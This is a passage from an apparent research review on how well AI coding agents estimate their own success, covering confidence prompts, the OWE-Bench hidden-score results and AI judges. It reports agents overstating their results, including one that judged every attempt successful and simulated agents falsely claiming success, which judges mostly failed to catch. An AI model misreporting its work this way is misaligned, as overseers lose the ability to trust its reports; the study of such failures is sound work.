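The record helped more when the agent wrote it before reading criticism. In a test on reports and calculations, 89% were correct when the agent wrote the record first, 65% when it wrote the record after reading the criticism, and 58% when it responded to the criticism in the ordinary way. But the record can also make an agent ignore real bugs. After receiving valid bug reports about its finished patches, Gemini 3.8 Flash made no edit in 10 of 26 cases with the record, compared with 4 of 24 without it.

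### Whole patches and single requirements

A patch with ten requirements works only if it meets all ten. If each has a 95% chance and the chances are independent, the patch has a 60% chance:

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60$$

A reviewer who checks a few requirements, finds them sound and states 95% confidence in the whole patch would be badly overconfident. Bui reports that models gave unreliable estimates for whole patches, but that their Brier scores were much better when the models rated only the requirement a user had challenged.

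Some of that improvement may occur only because single requirements pass more often than whole patches work. A model that always states 80% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.46 for patches if 30% of them work, and 0.16 for single requirements if 80% of them pass. Bui doesn't report AUROC for this comparison, so it's unclear whether models judge single requirements better or whether the same high confidence is more often justified.

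The same problem affects a prompt that Bui tested on difficult exam questions. The model drafts an answer, lists two to four claims that must all hold, rates its confidence in each, and rechecks the weakest. It then multiplies the ratings, so claims rated 80%, 75% and 80% give a final confidence of 48%. Brier scores improved for all four models, for example from 0.438 to 0.344 for Gemini 4.0 Argon, but all were still worse than 0.25. Accuracy rose by one to five points. But multiplying lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and the prompt also caps confidence at 80% if any claim is weak.

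### When the agent can run tests

Kaddour's reviewers could only read code. An agent that runs its program and sees whether it passes has evidence that reflection can't provide, so its estimates should be better.

The largest recent test suggests that running code helps an agent choose between solutions but doesn't eliminate its overconfidence. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Every model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. Agents could usually measure how well their solutions performed on provided cases, but their final scores were based on hidden cases.

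On a scale from 0 to 100, the agents scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided cases. Their forecasts of their hidden scores were 21 points too high on average. They therefore seem to have expected to do about as well on the hidden cases as on the provided ones, although the two averages may not cover exactly the same tasks. The agents predicted scores rather than probabilities of success, so their forecasts can't be compared directly with Kaddour's figures.

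The agents' own test results helped to rank solutions, even though they made all the solutions look better than they were. For the seven strongest models, choosing the best of eight attempts by hidden score would have added about 14 to 18 points over the average attempt. Choosing by the agent's own test results kept about half of that gain.

Agents can also misread or overstate their checks. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 judged every attempt successful, but manual checks confirmed only 57% of these successes. Having another model read the record of the work is a poor substitute for checking the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five AI judges with five kinds of prompt on simulated customer-service tasks. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting agents that falsely claimed success,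 partly because the judges relied on confident closing statements. A simple detector trained on word frequencies reached 0.83.

Testing and review can still improve the work itself. On 30 programming tasks, Bui found that Gemini 4.0 Argon solved 16 when working normally, 21 when it reviewed its changes before submitting, and 22 when it also listed its claims and rechecked the least certain ones. Most of the gain came from the plain review. On 64 shorter command-line tasks, however, the share solved fell from 45% to 33% with the full procedure, though the difference just missed statistical significance.
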